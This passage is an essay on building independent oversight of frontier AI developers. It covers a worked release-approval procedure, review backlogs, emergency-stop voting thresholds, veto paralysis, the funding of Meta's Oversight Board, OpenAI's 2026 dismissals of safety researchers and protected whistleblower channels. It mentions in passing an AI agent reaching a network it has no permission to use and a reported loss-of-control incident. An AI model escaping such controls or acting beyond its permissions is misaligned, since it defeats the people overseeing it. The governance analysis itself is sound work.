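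### An illustration: one release from start to finish

In this invented example, a developer wants to offer a new model to businesses as a programming assistant. A year earlier, the legislature accepted a standard set by a large citizen panel. Under that standard, a model with its safeguards on may give usable help with a cyberattack in at most 20 of 1,000 attempts. The standard specifies the number of attempts because small tests can mislead. A model exactly at the limit would give usable help at least three times in about a third of 100-attempt tests, but at least 30 times in only about 2 percent of 1,000-attempt tests.

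| Days | Step | Grounds for refusal | What enters the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files the hash of the finished package | Missing files or less access than the test plan requires | The hash, the plan and any refused access |
| 1–28 | Two validators test the package separately | None: validators report but do not decide | Methods, results, redactions and doubts |
| 29–31 | The developer replies to the reports | None | The reply and any corrections |
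| 32–38 | A standing panel of 25 citizens hears the evidence and votes | The model exceeds the limit, or the evidence is insufficient | The question, the vote and the reasons |
| 39–42 | Five key holders check the file, and at least three sign | A wrong hash, a missing report or vote, or an open appeal | Each signature, or the reason for withholding it |

On day 28 one validator reports 31 successful attempts in 1,000 and the other reports 28. On day 38 the panel votes 19 to 6 that the model fails the standard.

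The developer may appeal within three days if a panel member had an undisclosed conflict of interest, if the panel did not see important evidence, or if it misapplied the standard. A separate review panel would then have seven days to decide. Disagreeing with the standard is not a ground for appeal, because the legislature can change it for future models.

The developer strengthens the safeguards instead and files a new hash on day 45. The validators spend another 14 days repeating the tests and looking for new faults, and now count 11 and 9 successes. The panel meets again for four days and approves. The key holders then have four days to compare the new hash with the one in the new reports, and three of them sign on day 67. A holder who privately doubts that the model is safe has no ground to refuse, but can send the validators any evidence they missed.

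Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. Someone adds the outcome later. Most of the record has to exist before anyone acts, since a challenge recorded afterwards could not have changed the outcome. The overseers read the full record and the public gets a summary. Challengers' names stay confidential so that junior staff can object without being punished, but anyone who overrides a warning appears by name.

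A summary that gives only conclusions would have too little detail. Charnock and colleagues observe that detailed reports let readers judge whether a proposed remedy addresses the problem, although the extra exposure may make developers less willing to volunteer. In the illustration, readers would need to know how the new safeguards work in general terms and how the validators tried to defeat them.

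### Two clocks and a two-month release cycle

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two durations for every new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that an independent body defined in advance.

The clocks are meant to warn of review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the important open questions about the previous one. The proposal does not claim that control is lost once checking takes longer than building. Each developer should therefore publish a completion rule that states what reviewers must finish before the next major step can begin. Until a supervisor exists, the developer would keep the clocks and publish its definitions. A supervisor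 would later take over and keep the raw logs, because a developer could start the building clock late or define the review too narrowly.

In the illustration, checking takes 42 days if nothing goes wrong and 67 days with one repair, which is longer than the two-month release cycle. One late review would do little harm, but delays add up. Suppose reviews regularly take 75 days, a new model arrives every 60 days, and one team reviews the models in turn. The first model waits 75 days for a decision. The sixth arrives on day 300 and waits 150 days, until day 450.

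The build and checking times alone might not reveal this backlog. A developer can work on several models at once, so each might take 150 days to build even though a new one is ready every 60 days. If each check took 75 days, checking would take half as long as building, but the queue would still grow. Developers should therefore also publish the interval between releases.

A second review team would clear the queue in this example, if enough qualified validators could be found. Embedded evaluators could also begin some of the work during training, and reviewers could repeat tests only on the parts of a model that changed. Limiting repeat tests is risky because a small change can affect behaviour elsewhere in the model. If these measures are not enough, the next release would have to wait under the completion rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such binding pauses to take effect only once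 a set number of developers have signed up, as with a treaty, so that the first to sign does not fall behind those that have not.

Taking more time does not always improve a decision. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) treats the time people spend on a decision and its timeliness as separate aspects of human error. A careful review may be accurate but useless if the developer has already replaced the model.

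### Deadlock and defaults

The procedure can stall if the validators do not finish, the panel cannot reach the 13 votes needed for approval, or too few key holders respond. The rules must specify in advance what happens then. If a missing decision counted as approval, a developer could get a model approved by withholding evidence until the deadline passed, but if it counted as refusal, the overseers could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason.

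Refusal is the better default for a new release, because the developer can usually keep its previous model in service. But the developer should also have a right to a decision with reasons. In the illustration, if the panel or the key holders missed a deadline, the supervising authority would have seven days to call substitutes from a list drawn up beforehand. The validators' 28 days would begin only when they had all the access in their plan, so a developer could not use up their time by delaying access.

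### Emergency stops

How far to lower the threshold for an emergency stop depends on how often key holders miss a real emergency or see a false one. Suppose each of five holders independently recognises a real emergency with probability 0.6 and sees one where none exists with probability 0.02.

| Holders needed to stop the model | They stop a real emergency | They stop the model by mistake |
|---|---|---|
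| One of five | 0.990 | 0.096 |
| Two of five | 0.913 | 0.004 |
| Three of five | 0.683 | 0.0001 |

Letting any two of the five holders order a stop catches far more emergencies than requiring three, and mistaken stops remain rare. Both results depend on the holders judging independently. If all five rely on the same monitoring system and it fails, none of them will see the danger.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short, published list of actions that an outside supervisor could halt: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment. Concerns would normally go first to a named senior employee, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could also order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body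 could extend. A contract could create these powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that only a law would make them last, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract.

They do not specify how long an emergency stop should last. In the illustration, two key holders could halt a model for 72 hours. Neither the key holders nor the developer could lift or extend the stop. The independent body could do either by majority vote after hearing both sides. To extend the stop, it would have to state the evidence, an end date and what the developer must show to resume. The developer could appeal, but the stop would stay in force during the appeal. The same key holders could not order another stop on the same evidence, because two people could then keep a model offline permanently.

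If the independent body failed to meet within 72 hours, the stop would lapse. That protects developers from a stop that continues only because the body neglected to meet, but it could be disastrous in a real emergency, so the body would need members on call at all times. It should also record and review decisions not to order a stop.

Some stops could happen without a vote. After the stock market crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount. An AI developer could similarly configure its systems to halt when an agent reaches a network it has no permission to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that automatic rules still require human judgement, because someone has to define the trigger and verify that it has occurred.

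### Vetoes, paralysis and blame

Critics can fairly object that a system with many vetoes may never approve anything. If each body independently has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a safe model, three bodies with vetoes would block 27 percent of safe models, and ten would block 65 percent. Developers might respond by moving to another country or by using new models only internally, where rules on release do not apply.

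Requiring more approvals can also make each approver less careful. Sah and Stiglitz observe that more important decisions need approval from more people, so each person matters less, which may help explain why even senior officials feel powerless. Someone who feels this way may examine an AI model less carefully, trusting the others to catch any mistake. If each of the three bodies became so careless that it passed 60 percent of dangerous models, together they would pass 21.6 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent that one careful body would pass alone. Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves out this danger because it covers only people who act on the evidence they receive, not those who approve everything.

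Assigning blame is easier when each body answers a separate question. If a released model causes harm, investigators can use the record to check whether the validators missed a capability, the panel accepted a known risk, or the key holders signed without the required approvals. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, proposes designing decisions so that at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Requiring every approval fits this idea if a body counts as responsible when it could have prevented the harm. But shared responsibility encourages care only if failure has consequences, such as losing a designation or having to repeat the work without pay.

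Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviews judge whether people disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, not just whether the outcome was good. If reviews judged only outcomes, refusing would always be the safest choice for an overseer's career. They compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

The best answer to the fear of paralysis is to require fewer approvals for actions that people can easily undo. In the illustration, the rules might look like this:

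| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a model | Almost always | Two of five key holders, for 72 hours |
| Repairing a security flaw | Usually | Two of five key holders, with a validator's check afterwards |
| Offering a model on the developer's own machines | The developer can withdraw the model but cannot reverse harm already done | Two validators' reports, a panel majority and three of five key holders |
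| Publishing the weights | No | Two validators' reports, two-thirds of the panel and four of five key holders |

Most everyday changes would then avoid the full procedure, while publishing weights would require the strictest one. People will sometimes disagree about which decisions are reversible, because a model that its developer can switch off may still do lasting damage within minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat letting a system run as irreversible if the system acts faster than people can respond. By that test, some models that never leave the developer's machines would need the same approvals as published weights.

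## From written design to working body

No organisation yet combines validators, a citizen panel and key holders, so anyone founding one has to learn from bodies that do part of the job. The longest record comes from Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who rule on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Board works in a different field and does not test AI models or approve their release, but it has been through most of the stages a new body faces, from choosing a legal form to its first conflict with the company it oversees.

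### Founding authority

A body can get its authority from a law, a contract or a company's promise. A law binds developers that would rather not take part, but it takes time to put into effect. Illinois's SB 315 passed about 17 months before the first year of compulsory audits, and California's SB 813 was signed about 16 months before the deadline for its rules. A leading developer releases around eight models in that time.

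A contract can take effect within weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York clearing house, an association of banks that operated before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. This work was later done under statute. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the banks had a reason to police each other, since panic about one weak bank could spread to others, whereas a careless AI developer may gain an advantage over its rivals.

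An oversight body founded on a company's promise is the quickest kind to set up and the weakest. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

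The council's only formal power was to give advice, which it never had the chance to do. Google had chosen the members and could end the council without anyone else's consent. A published selection procedure might not have prevented the dispute about James, but it would have let the council's defenders justify the choice of members by more than Google's preference.

### The Oversight Board's trust

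Meta, then called Facebook, took much longer. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced the plan in November 2018. The company published a charter in September 2019, named the first 20 members in May 2020 and let users submit cases from October 2020. The Board issued its first decisions on 28 January 2021, more than 26 months after the announcement.

The company put a trust between itself and the Board. Under the charter, trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. The company still influenced the Board's original membership, because it chose the first trustees and co-chairs, then selected the other members together with those co-chairs.

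The company announced an initial $130 million for the trust in 2019 and later added $150 million. According to an Oversight Board statement, the contributions are irrevocable and can only go toward funding, managing and overseeing the Board. Once the money was in the trust, the company could not take it back to punish a decision.

The trust did not guarantee future funding. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Techyes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), a short note on reporting by the newsletter Platformer, describes a cut earlier in 2026 and plans for more cuts in 2027 and 2028. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* adds that Meta had considered abandoning the Board.

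In May 2026 Meta paid another $13 million into the trust, enough to keep the Board running through 2028. The Board's co-chair welcomed the payment as a renewed commitment (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The payment was less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate.

An irrevocable trust therefore protected the members' independence for a limited number of years, and they have more reason to please Meta as the balance falls. A trust that spent 4 percent of its capital each year would need $750 million to pay out $30 million a year indefinitely, far more than the $280 million Meta gave in its first two contributions. A compulsory levy on developers, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, would make such an endowment unnecessary.

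### Staff, vetting and premises

An oversight body that has funding still has to find staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading developers employ thousands. METR has placed six people at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, at least 72 percent of its staff.

Apollo Research is also sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That amounts to 24 months of one person's work, which a developer with 3,000 employees matches in less than an hour and a half. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of those employees do nothing that Apollo needs to examine, but the gap is still large enough that validators have to choose a few claims to test.

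Validators can grow quickly when investors see a market. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on industry tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. An oversight body may not be able to hire as fast because some of its staff will need security clearance. In 2025 a US background check for top-secret clearance typically took about eight months, and a new hire might have to wait that long to see classified evidence. Most staff should therefore work on material that needs no clearance.

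Developers have good reasons to want outside team members vetted for security. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of someone accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. But a developer that does the vetting itself can reject people it expects to be strict. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams it admitted in November, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A separate agency could vet candidates for security alone and answer yes or no.

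The body also needs its own premises and computers. Embedded evaluators can use a developer's equipment to examine its internal systems, but the body should keep drafts and members' discussions on its own computers, because a developer that runs the network could read a judgement before the members have agreed on it. A building that holds findings about several developers would attract spies, so the body should keep as few files as possible and hire people to try to break in before the first confidential file arrives.

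### Access and liability

The Oversight Board learned early how much it depended on Facebook for evidence. In 2021, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven, including some about how the design of its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The Board criticised the refusal but could not compel an answer.

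OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors leave the company with similar choices. Transluce, which is examining OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment, can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI emphasises how much it does share, listing source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of its models.

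Each of the three grounds for withholding information is legitimate in some cases. If the contract required the developer to name its ground in writing within five working days, refusing would take some effort and leave a record for an arbitrator.

Legal risk can also stop an examination. At a workshop in October 2024, experts called for "safe harbors", rules that protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test AI systems in good faith (Freedom to Tinker). Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind observed there that people who test ordinary software have rules about whom to tell of a weakness and when. AI evaluators often lack such rules, especially when a flaw in one model also affects companies that have built products on it. An oversight body should write its disclosure rules before its first test.

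A safe harbour would not help a validator that accidentally leaked a developer's secrets. Suppose the secrets are worth $10 billion and the chance of a leak is one in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. A validator of that size could not accept unlimited liability, so the contract has to cap it.

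German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor for ordinary negligence at €16 million. A similar cap for AI validators should not cover deliberate leaks or stop members of the public from suing over harm. The fund that pays the overseers should also cover their legal costs if a developer sues over an honest judgement, since a long lawsuit could bankrupt a small body even if it won.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

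Validators also depend on developers' staff, who know which logs matter and which warnings nobody answered. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes that link.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, traces the dispute to a 1 September news report claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face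 incident.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers have described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but a spokeswoman said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has not published details, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

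The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and says he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

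Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and METR has since hired him.

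The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have proof it cannot publish without revealing more about its models, or it could be using secrecy to hide a pretext. No independent party had the authority to examine the evidence, so neither side could clear its name. OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*), and Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

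The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October, asking the company to keep its commitment to outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with other safety researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, says they also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess" what is allowed. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

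On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight exists. They wanted answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also cites the New York Times for the claim that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, employees had a way to raise the problem internally, but using it did not help.

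OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors on 16 November. California sued the company the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

### What a protected channel would need to cover

Under Apollo's agreement, an employee can speak to an assessor in confidence only if OpenAI has approved the contact. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches the team, its members must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to more people. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The publication rule guards against rumours, but an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely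 to welcome a procedure that requires assessors to involve OpenAI first.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect outside validators. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite broader precedents from industry, including a US rule that protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns.

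For an AI oversight body, a protected channel would need at least these rules:

- It covers contractors, former employees and the validator's own staff as well as current employees. Nobody has to get permission before using it.
- It allows people to share confidential information that bears on a safety question, but only with named recipients at the validator, the oversight body or a public authority. Journalists and competitors are outside it.
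- The oversight body provides the messaging system and keeps the records. Staff then have no need for Signal, and the developer cannot read the messages.
- Protection extends to dismissal, demotion, loss of shares and legal threats. Departing staff cannot sign it away.
- A developer that suspects a leak can ask an independent reviewer to search the records for the secret in question. The reviewer tells the developer only whether someone broke the rules.
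- If a developer dismisses someone within a year of using the channel, it gives its reasons and evidence to the same reviewer, who can order back pay or reinstatement.

These rules would have protected OpenAI too. If its account is correct, a reviewer could have confirmed the misconduct without publishing a secret. Agreements that silence people after they leave must also end. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove a non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release most former employees from it (Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024)).

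Some leaks would still happen, and staff might use the channel to delay a justified dismissal, though the reviewer could reduce this risk by deciding within a few weeks. Without the channel, a validator would hear mainly from people the developer had selected.

### The first case and the first conflict

The Oversight Board began by ruling on individual posts, and overturned the company's decision in four of its first five cases. These were good first cases because the evidence was limited and the company could carry out each ruling within days. A similar first case for an AI oversight body would be a dispute about one redacted passage. A ruling on whether a new model is safe would be a poor start, because a mistake could end the body and nobody could tell for years whether the ruling had been right.

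Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and it has generally complied. It can reject policy recommendations but has to respond within 60 days, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75 percent. That is a good record for advice, though the percentage counts a minor wording change the same as one that loses the company money or political support.

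The limits of the Board's remit became clear in 2023. The Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board criticised the change in April as hasty but could not reverse it. An AI oversight body could be similarly limited if it could rule on individual releases but the developer alone decided how fast to train the next model.

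OpenAI's board had far more formal power when it tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board was part of the developer, not an outside oversight body, but it controlled the company through a nonprofit and answered to no shareholders. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days and a new board took over (24 Kanal's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*).

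Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but its money, computers and job offers were enough to get it reversed, because the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff and main investor. Unlike Google's council, OpenAI's directors had formal power, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last a week.

A body with stop authority would face the same pressure over a release worth billions, and would need its evidence and reasons ready to publish on the day it acts. Smaller powers would help, because a body that has already asked questions, issued warnings and ordered short pauses is more believable when it orders a long stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. A cloud provider that had agreed beforehand to respect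 a stop could not help the developer get around it.

### Publication, contract and law

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reaching such powers in three steps. Publication comes first because one developer can do it alone, without slowing its work or revealing what its models can do. The developer answers three questions:

1. Which people inside the company can stop a decision, and who is accountable for approving it?
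2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems develop new AI too quickly for people to review the results?

An answer counts only if it names a person, gives a date and includes a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened, for example by saying "We have not yet stopped anything." A description of the company's safety culture is not an acceptable answer.

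The second step is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions. Because a developer could leave the contract or move the work to a country it does not cover, the third step is a law with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write the law.

They also offer a term sheet (a short list of terms for discussion) for a small independent body that would judge the published answers, but nobody has founded that body.

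| Feature | Proposed terms | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether each answer contains the four required elements, without ratings or certificates | Whether a complete answer is true |
| Members | Five to seven named people, from AI safety, public health or a similar field, investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI | Who appoints the first members |
| Terms | Three years; only a majority of the other members can remove someone | Whether all the terms end together |
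| Money | A pooled levy on participating developers and investors, with at most 20 percent from one source and two years' funding committed before the first judgement | What happens when a contributor leaves |
| Publication | First judgements within eight weeks of the deadline and updates every six months, with the organisation's reply printed unchanged | How members deal with confidential evidence |
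| Ending | The body dissolves if no developer or fund has taken part after two years | What happens if they take part and change nothing |

The 20 percent limit means the body needs at least five contributors. If it cost $5 million a year, it would have to raise $10 million before its first judgement, with no more than $2 million from any one contributor. If it had only five and one left, the other four could not all stay within the limit. The body would do better to start with eight or ten, including investors that hold no large stake in a single developer.

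The term sheet also describes a weaker body than the rest of the proposal requires, one that would only read answers and not evaluate models. Elsewhere, Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent body to administer the evaluators' pay, define what counts as a complete review and extend emergency stops. Five to seven people cannot do all of that, and a body that judges developers' answers should not also manage a fund those developers pay into. It would be safer to set up the small body for its narrow task and a separate institution for the stops.

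### A small start or false assurance

The case for starting small is that large designs stall while people argue over details. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older safeguards, from the football referee to the flight recorder, and say that almost all began as one rule applied at one point. Sweden's council of senior judges, for instance, gives a public opinion on proposed laws before parliament votes. The council cannot stop a law, but a government that ignores its opinion has to do so openly.

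The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because it consists mostly of safeguards that people still remember. Small starts that led nowhere, like Google's council, are unlikely to appear on it. The Oversight Board is a less encouraging case. According to Social Media Today, it was meant to show how a government-appointed body could oversee all social media under the same rules. More than five years after the Board's first decisions, no such body exists in the United States, and the Board still depends on one company.

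A weak body can also do harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every laboratory to express support and most to publish something, but they expect much of what is published to be impossible to check. They also expect the market to conclude the problem is under control. Legislators might then postpone a law, and customers might ask fewer questions. Research on organisations has long found that some adopt a committee or a policy for the legitimacy it brings, without changing their daily work.

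Whether a small start is worthwhile depends largely on what the body claims. A body that reads published answers and says clearly that it has tested nothing would tell the public more than it knows now. But it would be dangerous if developers could present its approval as proof of safety. It should therefore issue no certificates, forbid developers to use its name in advertising, and state in every judgement what it cannot do.

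The body also needs a way to tell whether it has failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. The founders could commit to closing the body after two years if no decision has changed after a challenge, even if developers have taken part and praised it. A developer whose internal decisions are excellent might not need to change any, but this is improbable across several developers over two years.

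### An illustrative first year

The dates below are invented. They assume a foundation that starts with published answers and adds a limited contract with one developer.

| Date in 2027 | Task | Evidence that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Register the foundation and publish its remit | A two-page document that includes what the body cannot do |
| 1 March | Place two years' funding in an irrevocable trust | A bank statement and a list of contributors, none above 20 percent |
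| 31 March | Appoint seven members and begin vetting staff | Published interests, and terms that end in different years |
| 30 April | Sign a contract with one developer on access, redactions, liability and contact with staff | The published contract, with reasons for any omissions |
| 31 May | Open the protected channel | Three invented reports that reach the right person without the developer's knowledge |
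| 30 June | Finish the secure office | A report by outsiders who tried to break in |
| 1 July | Receive developers' answers to the three questions | A public list of who has answered |
| 26 August | Publish the first judgements | Named members, reasons and the developers' replies |
| 15 October | Let a trial jury of 25 citizens decide one disputed redaction | The vote, and the restored passage or the reason for removing it |
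| 15 November | Rehearse an emergency stop on a test model | The time from the first key holder's signature to the halt |
| 15 December | Publish the accounts, the mistakes and the number of decisions that changed | An outside auditor's confirmation |

Vetting that begins at the end of March would probably last until late November, so the body could not take cases involving classified evidence in its first year. The contract is the task most likely to run late, because it needs a developer's signature. If no developer signs by 30 April, the body can still judge public answers in August, but it should cancel the jury trial and the rehearsal, and publish the names of the developers it asked and the clauses they refused.
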